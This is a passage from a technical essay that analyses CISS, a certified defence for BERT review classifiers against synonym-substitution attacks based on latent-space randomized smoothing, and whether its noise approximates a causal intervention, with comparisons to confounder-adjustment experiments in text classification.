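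Earlier methods also added noise inside a network. In *MACER*, a paper on training smoothed image classifiers, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) credit Lecuyer and colleagues with first showing that Gaussian noise in an intermediate layer gives a guarantee. CISS adds a way to relate distances in the latent space to edits of a text.

### From distances to texts

An attacker chooses words, and the smoothing theorem concerns vectors. The link between them is the perturbation bound $\hat{R}$, a distance that no permitted edit can exceed:

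$$\|s(x) - s(\hat{x})\|_2 \le \hat{R} \quad \text{for every } \hat{x} \in \mathbb{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}(x).$$

If $\hat{R} \le R$, the prediction is the same for every permitted version of the review. This is because every permitted version has a representation within $\hat{R}$ of $s(x)$, and therefore within $R$. By the smoothing theorem, the winning label is the same everywhere within $R$ of $s(x)$.

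IBP gives a lower limit $s_l^i$ and an upper limit $s_u^i$ for each coordinate $i$ of the encoder's output. Zhao and colleagues take the larger of the two distances from the actual value $s^i(x)$ to these limits and combine the coordinates by Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\hat{R}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \max\left(s_u^i(x) - s^i(x),\; s^i(x) - s_l^i(x)\right)^2}.$$

This is the distance from $s(x)$ to the farthest corner of the box. It may overestimate how far the representation of a permitted text can be from $s(x)$, because the box may be larger than the set of representations that permitted texts can reach, and its farthest corner may not correspond to any text. The ball of radius $\hat{R}$ also includes many points outside the box.

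Take an invented encoder with eight coordinates, each of which can move by at most 0.5. Then

$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{8 \times 0.5^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

Certification uses a simpler formula for $R$. If label A gets a share $p_A$, the others together get $1 - p_A$, so $p_B$ can be at most that. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This treats all the losing votes as if they went to a single label, which is exact when there are two labels, as on IMDB, and conservative when there are more.

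When $\sigma = 1$, a $p_A$ of 0.95 gives $R = 1.64$, which exceeds 1.41, so the review has a certificate. If $p_A$ is 0.90, $R$ is only 1.28 and there is no certificate. The label might still stay the same under every permitted edit, but the method cannot prove it. A certificate requires $p_A$ to be above $\Phi(1.41)$, or about 0.92.

$\hat{R}$ also grows with the number of coordinates. If 100 coordinates could each move by 0.5, $\hat{R}$ would be 5, and the review would need a vote share above 99.9999% at $\sigma = 1$. An encoder whose output has many coordinates therefore has to keep the movement of each one very small.

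### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, because that would require averaging BERT's decisions over every possible value of the noise. Zhao and colleagues estimate it with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues:

1. Run the classifier on 50 noisy copies of $s(x)$ and note the most frequent label.
2. Run it on 30,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on $p_A$ that is correct with 99.9% confidence ($\alpha = 0.001$).
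4. If the limit is above one half and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ of the limit is at least $\hat{R}$, issue the certificate. Otherwise abstain.

The first 50 copies serve only to choose the label. Reusing them for the estimate would bias it upwards, since the chosen label is the one that happened to do well on them.

If 28,500 of the 30,000 votes go to one label, the observed share is 0.95 and the lower limit is about 0.946. This reduces $R$ from 1.64 to about 1.61, so the certificate in the example still holds. The certificate is statistical, and for each review the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing one wrongly. Over the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, that means at most 25 wrong certificates on average.

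Sampling also limits the radius one can certify. Even if all $t$ votes agree, the lower limit is only $\alpha^{1/t}$, which with 30,000 votes gives a maximum radius of about $3.50\sigma$. A radius of $4\sigma$ would take more than 200,000 unanimous votes. In these experiments, no review with $\hat{R}$ above $3.50\sigma$ can get a certificate, however robust its label is.

Ordinary prediction needs fewer draws. CISS counts the votes for the two leading labels and abstains if two equally likely labels could plausibly have produced those counts. When Cohen and colleagues used this rule with $\alpha = 0.001$ on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000.

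An attacker may be able to exploit this. The certificate guarantees that the right label would keep more than half of the votes in an unlimited sample, but the lead may be small. In the example with $p_A = 0.95$ and $\hat{R} = 1.41$, the worst permitted edit could reduce the right label's share to $\Phi(1.64 - 1.41)$, or about 59%. With 100 draws, a vote of 59 to 41 is too close to pass the test, so CISS would usually abstain on the edited review. With 10,000 draws, it would almost certainly give the right answer.

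Certifying the IMDB test set took Zhao and colleagues about 12 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor. That is 1.7 seconds per review, or more than 17,000 noisy copies per second. BERT could hardly reach this rate on full-length reviews, so the decoder probably gives it a much shorter input, though the paper does not state the input's size. IBP certificates for a small network take far less time because they need no sampling, and Jia and colleagues computed them for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds.

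### Training for the certificate

A network trained only on clean representations would probably classify noisy ones badly, because the noise moves them far from anything in the training data. CISS therefore adds noise during training as well. Its classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over reviews and noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[-\log f_y(s(x)+n)\right].$$

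This loss rewards correct predictions under noise but does not stop the encoder from placing synonyms far apart. A second loss compares the two radii:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max(0,\; \hat{R} - R + m)\right].$$

The margin $m$ sets how far $R$ must exceed $\hat{R}$ before a review stops adding to the loss. Zhao and colleagues use $m = 1$. With $\hat{R} = 1.41$ and $R = 1.64$, the review already has a certificate but still adds $1.41 - 1.64 + 1 = 0.77$ to the loss. It adds nothing once $R$ reaches 2.41.

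Training adjusts a network's coefficients in small steps, and a small step usually changes no votes, so the vote count can't guide the adjustments. Zhai and colleagues solved this by proving the same radius formula for average probabilities instead of vote shares. CISS trains on the averages and certifies with votes. The resulting radii can differ widely. If the network assigns the right label a probability of 0.7 on every noisy copy, the averages give $R = 0.52\sigma$, while the unanimous votes can give up to $3.50\sigma$.

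The $\max$ in the loss also comes from Zhai and colleagues. $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes very steep near 1, with a slope of about 10 at 0.95 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. Rewarding ever larger radii would therefore make training unstable, and the cut-off from the $\max$ prevents this.

For images, Zhai and colleagues compare $R$ with a fixed distance. In CISS, $\hat{R}$ depends on the encoder, so training can reduce the loss in two ways. It can make the decoder and BERT more reliable under noise, which raises $R$, or make the encoder pull permitted versions of a text closer together, which lowers $\hat{R}$. Pulling them too close could erase differences that matter, but the classification loss discourages this.

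The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}},$$

with $\gamma = 4$ in the main experiments. If $\gamma m \ge 1$, this sum is an upper bound on the certification error, meaning the share of reviews for which $R \le \hat{R}$. To see why, consider one such review. Its value of $\hat{R} - R + m$ is at least $m$, so it contributes at least $\gamma m \ge 1$ to the sum. This includes misclassified reviews, for which $R$ is negative. All other reviews contribute at least zero. The average over all reviews is therefore at least the share that fail.

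The published proof handles misclassified reviews separately and assumes that their cross-entropy is at least 1. This assumption requires base-2 logarithms, since the natural logarithm gives only 0.69 when the right label has a probability of one half. The simpler argument avoids this problem, so the bound holds with either logarithm.

The bound is less useful in practice than it sounds. It applies to the true averages over the noise, but Zhao and colleagues draw the noise only once per review in each training step. Zhai and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 with 16 draws than with one. The bound also concerns average probabilities, but the certificates depend on votes. It is also loose, because with $\gamma = 4$ and $m = 1$ every failing review adds at least 4 to the sum.

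Zhao and colleagues first train with the classification loss alone until it stops improving. They then add the second loss and raise $\gamma$ gradually.

### Which settings matter

To test the settings, Zhao and colleagues retrained CISS with different values of $\gamma$ and $m$ and measured certified accuracy under word substitution. To save time, they used $\alpha = 0.05$ and 300 draws instead of 30,000. With the standard settings, this lowered certified accuracy only slightly, from 90.58% to 90.47% on Yelp and from 76.45% to 75.25% on IMDB.

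| $\gamma$ | $m$ | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 73.38% | 48.13% |
| 2 | 1 | 89.72% | 71.20% |
| 4 | 1 | 90.47% | 75.25% |
| 8 | 1 | 90.15% | 74.37% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 81.70% | 66.40% |
| 4 | 0 | 89.65% | 70.26% |
| 4 | 2 | 90.33% | 75.20% |

The second loss needs enough weight, because cutting $\gamma$ from 4 to 0.25 lowers performance by 17 points on Yelp and 27 on IMDB. A negative margin is harmful because with $m = -0.5$, a review stops adding to the loss while $\hat{R}$ is still 0.5 larger than $R$, so training can leave it without a certificate.

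The results are only weak evidence for the condition $\gamma m \ge 1$, though Zhao and colleagues take them as support for it. The setting $\gamma = 4$, $m = 0$ violates the condition but does almost as well as $\gamma = 2$, $m = 1$, which meets it. On IMDB, results keep improving well after the condition is met. A simpler reading is that accuracy rises with the pressure on $\hat{R} - R$ and then levels off.

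The 300-draw results also show how close together the encoder places the permitted versions of a review. With 300 draws and $\alpha = 0.05$, the largest certifiable radius is about $2.33\sigma$. Since 90.47% of Yelp reviews got a certificate at $\sigma = 1$, at least that share had an $\hat{R}$ of at most 2.33, even though an attacker may replace every word that has a listed synonym.

The noise level hardly affects CISS's certified accuracy, which on Yelp was 90.30% at $\sigma = 0.5$, 90.47% at 1, 90.43% at 2 and 90.14% at 4. It matters much more for smoothed image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues' classifier was right on 81% of unaltered images at $\sigma = 0.25$ but could certify none against moves of length 1. At $\sigma = 1$, it was right on only 45% but could certify 32% at that distance.

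The difference comes from the scale of the space. Pixels have a fixed scale, so stronger noise hides more of the picture. The latent space of CISS has whatever scale the encoder learns. Suppose someone multiplies $\sigma$ by $k$. If the encoder also multiplies its output by $k$, and the decoder begins by dividing its input by $k$, then BERT receives exactly what it received before:

$$f\!\left(\frac{k\,s(x) + k\,n}{k}\right) = f(s(x) + n).$$

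The vote shares are the same, $R$ and $\hat{R}$ are both $k$ times as large, and the same reviews get certificates. A radius of 1.64 in this space is therefore meaningful only as a ratio to $\hat{R}$.

The margin does not rescale automatically, which may account for some of the small differences that remain. For the rescaled network,

$$\gamma \max(0,\; k\hat{R} - kR + m) = k\gamma \max\left(0,\; \hat{R} - R + \frac{m}{k}\right).$$

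Training with $\sigma = 4$, $\gamma = 4$ and $m = 1$ is thus equivalent to training with $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 16$ and $m = 0.25$, provided the encoder and decoder can adapt freely. The product $\gamma m$ is 4 in both cases. The insensitivity to $\sigma$ leaves users one fewer setting to tune, but it depends on training the encoder together with the noise. If someone fixed the encoder before varying $\sigma$, the usual trade-off would probably return.

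### What the proof rests on

The robustness proof uses the bound $\hat{R}$ on how far edits move the representation, the Gaussian shape of the noise, and the vote shares. It involves no confounder and does not depend on whether the text causes the label, so the certificate would be equally valid if the causal graph of Zhao and colleagues were wrong, or if the noise had nothing to do with a reviewer's style. Kaddour and colleagues summarise the argument for smoothing by writing that the classifier models $p(y|do(x))$ "and is therefore robust" against moves of limited length, but the proof does not make that inference.

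The proof holds even for a classifier that has learned nothing. If a classifier labels every review positive, that label wins all the votes at every point of the latent space. If the encoder's output is also constant, $\hat{R}$ is zero, and every review gets a certificate. On IMDB this classifier would have a certified accuracy of 50%, more than CISS achieved with $\gamma = 0.25$. A certified accuracy well above 50% shows that training combined accuracy with stability, but not that the method estimates $p(y|do(x))$.

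The certificate covers only the edits used to compute $\hat{R}$, which Zhao and colleagues take from the substitution table of Jia and colleagues. (Zhao and colleagues describe the table as based on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, but Jia and colleagues used GloVe only for the classifier's input and a different set for the substitutions.) Coverage within this table is broad, because the number of replacements is unlimited and Zhao and colleagues drop a filter that Jia and colleagues applied in testing to exclude replacements to which a language model assigned too low a probability in context.

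The certification procedure would work for any other set of edits for which $\hat{R}$ can be calculated. Jia and colleagues thought interval bounds could in principle handle typing errors, but they left insertions and deletions to future work. An inserted word shifts every later word by one position, which can move the encoder's output outside the box that IBP calculated.

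## When Gaussian noise approximates the intervention

CISS learns from ordinary labelled reviews, with no record of who wrote them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless read its output as an estimate of

$$p(y|do(x)) = \iint p(c|x)\,p(y|c,n)\,p(n)\,dc\,dn.$$

Zhao and colleagues turn this formula into an algorithm by replacing each factor with something a computer can supply. Below, $\varepsilon$ stands for the injected noise and $n$ for the real confounder, here the type of reviewer. They write $n$ for both.

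| Factor | Meaning | Replacement in CISS |
|---|---|---|
| $p(c\mid x)$ | The content of the text | A point mass at $s(x)$ |
| $p(y\mid c,n)$ | How reviewers of type $n$ label content $c$ | $f_y(s(x)+\varepsilon)$ |
| $p(n)$ | The share of each type in the population | A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ |

The paper concludes that the smoothed classifier models the causal effect if the network "mimics" $p(y|x,n)$ well, but it does not test this condition.

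The point mass is harmless if $s(x)$ represents only the content. But the encoder learns any feature that helps predict the label, including jargon, which is predictive in the training data.

The Gaussian noise has no connection with the people who wrote the reviews, and its width $\sigma$ does not estimate anything in the population. Its shape is a minor problem, even though reviewer types do not follow a bell curve. If 30% of reviewers are professionals, every noise value below $-0.52\sigma$ can stand for "professional", because 30% of a bell curve lies there.

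The middle replacement discards information. $p(y|c,n)$ depends on content and reviewer separately, but $f$ receives only their supposed sum. In a one-dimensional latent space, a text at 2 with noise of 1 would look the same to the network as a text at 1 with noise of 2, so the network could not account for a severe professional in one case and a generous casual reviewer in the other.

### Noise as a separate variable

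Giving $f$ the noise as a separate input would solve that problem and expose a worse one. The computer draws $\varepsilon$ independently of the text and the label, so knowing it does not help to predict the label, and $p(y|x,\varepsilon) = p(y|x)$. The back-door formula then gives

$$\int p(y|x,\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = p(y|x)\int p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = p(y|x).$$

This is the observational distribution, unchanged by the adjustment. In the kidney-stone example, it would be like tossing a coin for each patient and adjusting for the result instead of stone size. Apart from chance differences, surgery would succeed in 78.0% of cases in both the heads and tails groups, and PCNL in 82.6%. The averages would therefore stay the same, and PCNL would still look better even though it is the worse treatment.

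Randomness can replace an intervention when it acts on the confounder itself. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes data augmentation that randomises the confounder as equivalent to an intervention. For reviews, this would mean rewriting the training texts so that jargon appeared at random, without changing the labels, so jargon would no longer help predict them. This method requires knowing that jargon is the confounder, and CISS tries to work without that knowledge.

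Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) give a more general condition in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They treat random changes to the input as a *soft intervention*, which alters how the input arises without fixing its value. This is valid if the changes do not affect the input's true influence on the outcome. For a linear Gaussian model, they prove that such changes never increase confounding bias, and reduce it only if they move the input along features that carry the spurious correlation. CISS adds noise to every latent coordinate, including any that carry content, so it does not generally leave the input's true influence on the outcome unchanged.

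### Averaging over neighbouring texts

The noise in CISS has an effect because it blurs the position of each text. During training, $f$ sees a noisy point $z$ but not the review it came from. To minimise the classification loss, it should give each label the share that label has among the reviews that could have produced $z$, counting the likelier sources more heavily. With a fixed encoder, and $\varphi_\sigma$ for the density of the noise, the ideal network is

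$$f_y(z) = \frac{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\varphi_\sigma(z-s(x'))\,p(y|x')}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\varphi_\sigma(z-s(x'))}.$$

The prediction for a text $x$ averages this over points scattered around $s(x)$. The result is another weighted average of the observational probabilities of texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[f_y(s(x)+\varepsilon)\right] = \sum_{x'} w(x'|x)\,p(y|x').$$

The weights add up to 1. A text $x'$ has a large weight if it is common and its representation is close to $s(x)$ relative to $\sigma$. I call the texts with appreciable weight the neighbours of $x$.

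To compare this with the intervention, suppose that all the neighbours have the same content $c$ as $x$. In the causal graph, the label depends only on content and reviewer, so $p(y|x') = \int p(y|c,n)\,p(n|x')\,dn$ for each neighbour. The smoothed prediction becomes

$$\int p(y|c,n)\left[\sum_{x'} w(x'|x)\,p(n|x')\right]dn.$$

This equals $p(y|do(x))$ if the expression in brackets equals $p(n)$. Noise in the latent space therefore reproduces the intervention under two conditions:

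1. The neighbours of a text share its content.
2. Each type of reviewer is as common among the neighbours as in the whole population.

If either condition fails, the answer can still come out right, but only because errors happen to cancel.

In the jargon example, a quarter of the reviews with the favourable content contain jargon. If the encoder puts both versions at the same point, the smoothed prediction averages their observational probabilities, $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.45 = 0.75$, which is the interventional value. If the encoder keeps them far apart, each version is its own only neighbour and nothing changes. The formula for the ideal network gives the values in between, assuming there are no other reviews nearby:

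| Distance between the versions | Plain | With jargon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Very large | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The predicted label flips when the distance exceeds about $3.3\sigma$. At a distance of $2\sigma$, adding jargon does not change the label, but neither prediction is close to 0.75. So a classifier can resist the attack and still estimate the interventional distribution badly.

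Even a perfect encoder may not meet the second condition. Suppose it puts all texts with the same content at one point and keeps different contents far apart. A text's neighbours then reflect the mix of people who write reviews with that content, $p(n|c)$, so the smoothed prediction is $p(y|c)$. In the example this made no difference, because professionals wrote 30% of the reviews with this content and 30% of all reviews. If they wrote 60% of the reviews with this content, the prediction would be $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.60$, but the correct interventional value would still be 0.75. Correcting the prediction would require giving the professionals' reviews less weight, and CISS has no record of which reviews are theirs. Jargon still could not change the prediction.

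### What noise does to a linear model

Without a suitable encoder, the noise does little, as linear classifiers illustrate. A linear classifier assigns one label if $w \cdot z + b$ is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding $\varepsilon$ changes this sum by $w \cdot \varepsilon$, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so the label of the clean point gets more than half the votes however strong the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier is identical to the original and that the certified radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. A linear classifier that counts jargon against a review will do so equally after smoothing.

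Training with noise does change a linear model. Suppose it predicts a numerical label $y$ as $w \cdot z$, with all variables centred at zero, and training minimises the squared error. The noise is independent of $y$ and $z$ and averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - w\cdot(z+\varepsilon))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - w\cdot z)^2\right] + \sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights, as in *ridge regression*, a standard technique against overfitting. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and coordinate $j$ has variance $v_j$, the best weight is

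$$w_j = \frac{v_j}{v_j+\sigma^2}\,w_j^{0},$$

where $w_j^{0}$ is the best weight without noise. The factor depends on how much the coordinate varies and not on whether it affects the label or merely correlates with it. Take $\sigma = 1$ and a content coordinate with variance 1, which keeps half its weight. A jargon coordinate with variance 4 keeps 80%, so the noise makes the model rely relatively more on jargon. If the jargon coordinate has variance 0.25, it keeps only 20%.

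Something similar holds for neural networks. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) credits Bishop with proving in 1995 that weak input noise acts approximately like a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the input. According to *Staying on the Manifold* (2025), training with noise therefore favours functions that are flat around the training points. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021), the penalty depends on the feature matrix, the activation function and the noise variance, none of which contains information about causes.

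Ridge regression can still reduce confounding in some cases. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) considers a model in which many hidden sources influence both the inputs and the outcome through randomly chosen coefficients. The confounding then tends to distort the weights most in directions where the inputs vary little. Ridge regression shrinks the weights most in those directions, so it can bring them closer to the causal ones even with unlimited data. Janzing asks readers not to repeat this result without its strong assumptions. For reviews, the corresponding assumption would be that style varies less than content in the latent space.

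One would also have to choose the right amount of noise. In Janzing's setting, cross-validation (testing on held-out data from the same source) cannot identify it, because the held-out data have the same confounding. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) shows that the best penalty for causal purposes rises with the strength of confounding and can be zero or even negative when the causal signal dominates. In the simulations of *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026), a uniform ridge penalty chosen by predictive accuracy gave a causal error several times as large as one chosen with knowledge of the true effect. Zhao and colleagues tune their settings for certified accuracy, which is a sensible target for a defence but does not measure confounding.

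### What the second loss adds

Zhao and colleagues combine the noise with a loss on $\hat{R} - R$, which they describe as a way to align the Gaussian with the attacker's perturbations so that the noise can smooth them out. The loss pushes the encoder to contract the latent space in the directions in which synonym swaps move a text.

In the linear model, this contraction provides the selectivity that the noise lacks. A coordinate with variance 1 keeps half its influence when $\sigma = 1$. If the encoder shrinks its spread tenfold, the variance falls to 0.01 and the coordinate keeps about 1%. Contraction brings the permitted versions of a text close enough to count as neighbours, which moves the jargon example towards the top row of the table.

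The substitution table determines which directions contract, so the contraction removes confounding only to the extent that the confounder affects the choice between listed synonyms. Suppose the table lists "cinematography" as a replacement for "camerawork". The encoder then learns to treat the two words alike, which removes some of the confounding if professionals prefer "cinematography". The encoder also learns to ignore swaps unrelated to any confounder, such as "found" for "discovered". But it can still detect a professional's habit of opening with the director's earlier work, because no swap in the table changes that habit.

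If the contraction were complete, two versions of a review would have the same representation and get the same prediction even at $\sigma = 0$, so stability would not require noise. The method needs noise to stabilize predictions across whatever distance remains between the representations, and to provide the certificate.

### The warning from 2021 and the best reply

Tang and colleagues raised the main objection a year before CISS, and Hanwang Zhang is an author of both papers. They point out that nobody can adjust for an unknown confounder without assumptions, and that many defences, including randomized smoothing, rest on the assumption that some artificial noise $\varepsilon$ is the confounder. Nothing guarantees this, they write, and a defence that relies on it will at best resist a subset of the possible confounders. Their own method, CiiV, therefore uses an instrumental variable instead.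 Zhao and colleagues cite the paper but do not address this objection.

The best available answer is that Tang and colleagues had noise on pixels in mind, whereas the encoder in CISS adapts to the noise. The encoder could learn to place texts that differ only in style within $\sigma$ of one another and texts that differ in content farther apart, which would largely meet the two conditions.

Training may not produce an encoder that merges the two versions of a text, because the classification loss favors separating them. In the jargon example, an encoder that merges the versions has an average loss of 0.56, while one that separates them completely has 0.49, because jargon predicts the label in the training data. Only the second loss counteracts this, and only for swaps in the table.

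Two studies examine how language models separate meaning from wording. Both use general-purpose models rather than the small encoder in CISS, and sentences written by language models rather than reviewers. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) produced 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a changed meaning for each of 1,400 sentences. In nine models, they looked for directions in which changes of meaning moved the representation a lot and paraphrases moved it little. For the groups they report, only 1% to 2% of the difference between sentences with different subjects lay outside these directions.

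That looks like the separation CISS needs, but swapping parts of the representations gave a less clear-cut result. Dasgupta and colleagues measured the shift in each model's output with KL divergence, which is zero if the output doesn't change.

| Part replaced | Taken from a paraphrase | Taken from a sentence with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning directions | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 |
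| Everything else | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 |

The remainder should contain only wording and style, but replacing it with the remainder from a paraphrase changed the output about three times as much as replacing the meaning part did. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the remainder probably still contains some meaning. They also had to find separate directions for each group of sentences and do not claim that one set works for all, whereas CISS uses the same noise everywhere.

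A follow-up, *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026), is more directly relevant to noise that is equal in all directions. It compares the squared movement of the representation caused by changes of meaning with that caused by paraphrases, in seven models. Along random directions the ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86, so paraphrases moved the representation more. Noise wide enough to cover the paraphrases would also cover many changes of meaning, so the neighbours would not share the same content.

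Ahtesham and Zhong's training results support the reply. When they learned a shared set of directions with a penalty on movement under paraphrase, the ratio rose to between 1.05 and 2.05, compared with 1.02 or lower without the penalty. The gain extended to casual and technical paraphrases when those styles were held out of training, with ratios between 1.47 and 2.56. An encoder trained to ignore some changes of wording may therefore ignore others, perhaps including jargon.

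However, the separation varied by type of change. In the four models with detailed results, the ratio was 1.69 to 4.82 for negation but only 0.60 to 0.83 for attribute changes, which are probably the closest of the tested types to turning a "gripping" film into a "tedious" one.

Ahtesham and Zhong also came close to testing the first condition. They used the learned directions to find which of the 1,400 original sentences was nearest to each paraphrase. It was the sentence that had been paraphrased in 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 29% when they used the directions of greatest overall variation. Most paraphrases were therefore nearest to a sentence with different content. This is less of a problem for sentiment, since two favourable reviews of different films can be good neighbours.

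Neither study recorded anything comparable to reviewer type, so the second condition is untested. Checking it for CISS would require encoding reviews with known authors and counting how often professionals appear among each text's neighbours.

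## Experiments in which the confounder is known

When researchers know the confounder for every text, they can change its association with the label between training and testing and see whether adjusting for it helps. Landeiro and Culotta did this in 2016 for three tasks.

| Texts | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets of 6,000 users | New York or Los Angeles | The user's gender |
| 50,000 IMDB reviews | Positive or negative | Whether the film is a horror film |
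| Speeches in the Canadian parliament | Liberal or Conservative | Whether the speaker's party governs |

### Changing the link

The label $y$ and the confounder $z$ are each either 0 or 1. For the tweets and the film reviews, Landeiro and Culotta varied $b = P(y=1|z=1)$ from 0.1 to 0.9, independently in the training and test sets, by choosing which texts to include. They did not change any text or label. They kept $P(y)$ and $P(z)$ fixed, so a drop in accuracy could not come from a change in how common a label was.

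Half of the Twitter users are men and half live in New York. With $b = 0.9$, 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the sample are New Yorkers, which gives a correlation of 0.8 between being male and living in New York. With $b = 0.1$, the correlation is −0.8. If a classifier is trained on one sample and tested on the other, the correlation changes by 1.6, and any association it learned between men's vocabulary and living in New York is reversed in the test data.

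### How two extra features carry out the adjustment

The classifier is a logistic regression. It gives each word a coefficient, adds up the coefficients of the words in a text, and converts the total $t(x)$ into a probability with an S-shaped function $\Lambda$. For the adjustment, Landeiro and Culotta add two features in training. One has the value $v$ for men and 0 for women, and the other has the reverse. At test time the classifier does not receive the gender, so it makes a prediction for each and averages them by the back-door formula:

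$$\sum_z p(z)\,\Lambda(t(x) + a_z),$$

where $a_z$ is what the gender features add to the total.

Averaging has very little effect in this model. $\Lambda$ always rises with $t(x)$, so the average does too, and averaging doesn't change how the texts rank by score. It can only move the cut-off between the labels, so the protection has to come mainly from training, where the gender features change the coefficients of the words.

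That happens because training penalises the square of every coefficient. If the gender features already account for the surplus of men among the New Yorkers, words that merely indicate gender add little to the fit, and the penalty pushes their coefficients towards zero. Raising $v$ from 1 to 10 strengthens the effect, because a gender coefficient one tenth as large then contributes the same amount to the prediction and adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty.

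With $b = 0.9$, the adjustment moved the coefficients of "makeup", "bestie" and other words typical of one gender close to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their magnitude. It also corrected signs. Some words were associated with one city in the whole sample but with the other among men and among women separately, the same reversal as in the kidney-stone table. Under strong bias, such words became much more common in the unadjusted classifier, but not in the one with $v = 10$.

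CISS has the averaging step but no record of the confounder in training, which is where this method gets its robustness.

### Results under a shifted link

Landeiro and Culotta compared the adjustment with four alternatives:

- **Ordinary logistic regression** ignores the confounder.
- **Subsampling** discards training texts until all four combinations of label and confounder are equally common.
- **Matching** trains on pairs of texts that have the same confounder value but different labels.
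- **Summing out** predicts label and confounder jointly, then adds up the probabilities for each label.

In one dataset, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the mismatch grew. In one setting, the adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. The effects were largest on Twitter. When the two correlations differed by more than about 0.6, subsampling and adjustment with $v = 10$ were about 15 points more accurate than adjustment with $v = 1$, about 20 points more accurate than ordinary regression and matching, and up to 30 points more accurate than summing out. With no mismatch, the stronger adjustment lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

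The effect was much smaller on the film reviews. Only about 18% of the films are horror, and every method except subsampling scored between roughly 75% and 81%. Subsampling did about ten points worse because it discards most of the data. Across the two datasets, the strong adjustment beat ordinary regression at 19 levels of mismatch, lost at 8, and showed no significant difference at 5.

Even the largest shift in the genre link lowered an ordinary classifier's score on IMDB by at most about six points, whereas TextFooler lowered BERT's by 77. The comparison is rough, since the classifiers differ and genre is only one of many possible confounders, but it gives little reason to think that confounding by genre explains the fragility of review classifiers.

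The Canadian data needed no resampling because the Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the correlation between being Liberal and governing went from 1 to −1. The 36th Parliament has no Liberals in opposition, so a classifier cannot learn from its speeches alone to separate the language of a party from the language of government. The back-door formula needs $p(y|x,z)$ for both values of $z$, which no adjustment can recover from a perfect correlation. Landeiro and Culotta therefore added speakers from the 39th Parliament a few at a time. With five added, subsampling led the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment overtook subsampling at 58 added speakers and finished one point ahead.

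Shifts also arise gradually. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as the confounding topic. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on periods from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between party and topic changed by up to 0.4. At the largest change, the ordinary classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64. The adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher.

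### When adjusting does not help

The 2018 paper also tested two confounders at once on Yelp reviews. Adjusting for a business's location and whether it sold food improved F1 by up to 15% under a shift, and F1 never fell below 98% of the ordinary classifier's score. In a second test, which used food and the reviewer's gender, adjusting for food gave a gain of up to 20%, but adjusting for gender made the predictions slightly worse.

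A linear model explains the difference. Suppose the label depends on a text feature $x$ and a confounder $z$ as $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z$, and that $z = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x$ on average. Leaving out $z$ changes the coefficient of $x$ from $\beta_1$ to

$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1.$$

The error is a product, so it is zero if the confounder is unrelated to the label or to the text. A classifier trained to predict the writer's gender from Yelp reviews reached an F1 of only 0.64, so the text barely reveals gender and there was little confounding to remove. Landeiro and Culotta suspect that the extra features led to overfitting. Choosing the wrong confounder therefore does fairly little harm in this case, but it has no benefit.

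Mislabelling the right confounder is a more serious problem. With correct gender labels, Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but it lost much of this benefit when they deliberately mislabelled the gender of some Twitter users in the training data. If half the labels were wrong, adjusting for them would be no better than adjusting for random labels.

A year earlier, Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, had tried to manage without recorded confounders. They trained a separate classifier to guess each user's gender and adjusted for the guesses. Errors in the guesses make the correlation between gender and city look weaker than it is, so the adjustment removes too little. Their best remedy estimates the true correlation $\hat r$ from the observed one $r'$:

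$$\hat r = r'\sqrt{1 + \frac{V_e}{V_z}},$$

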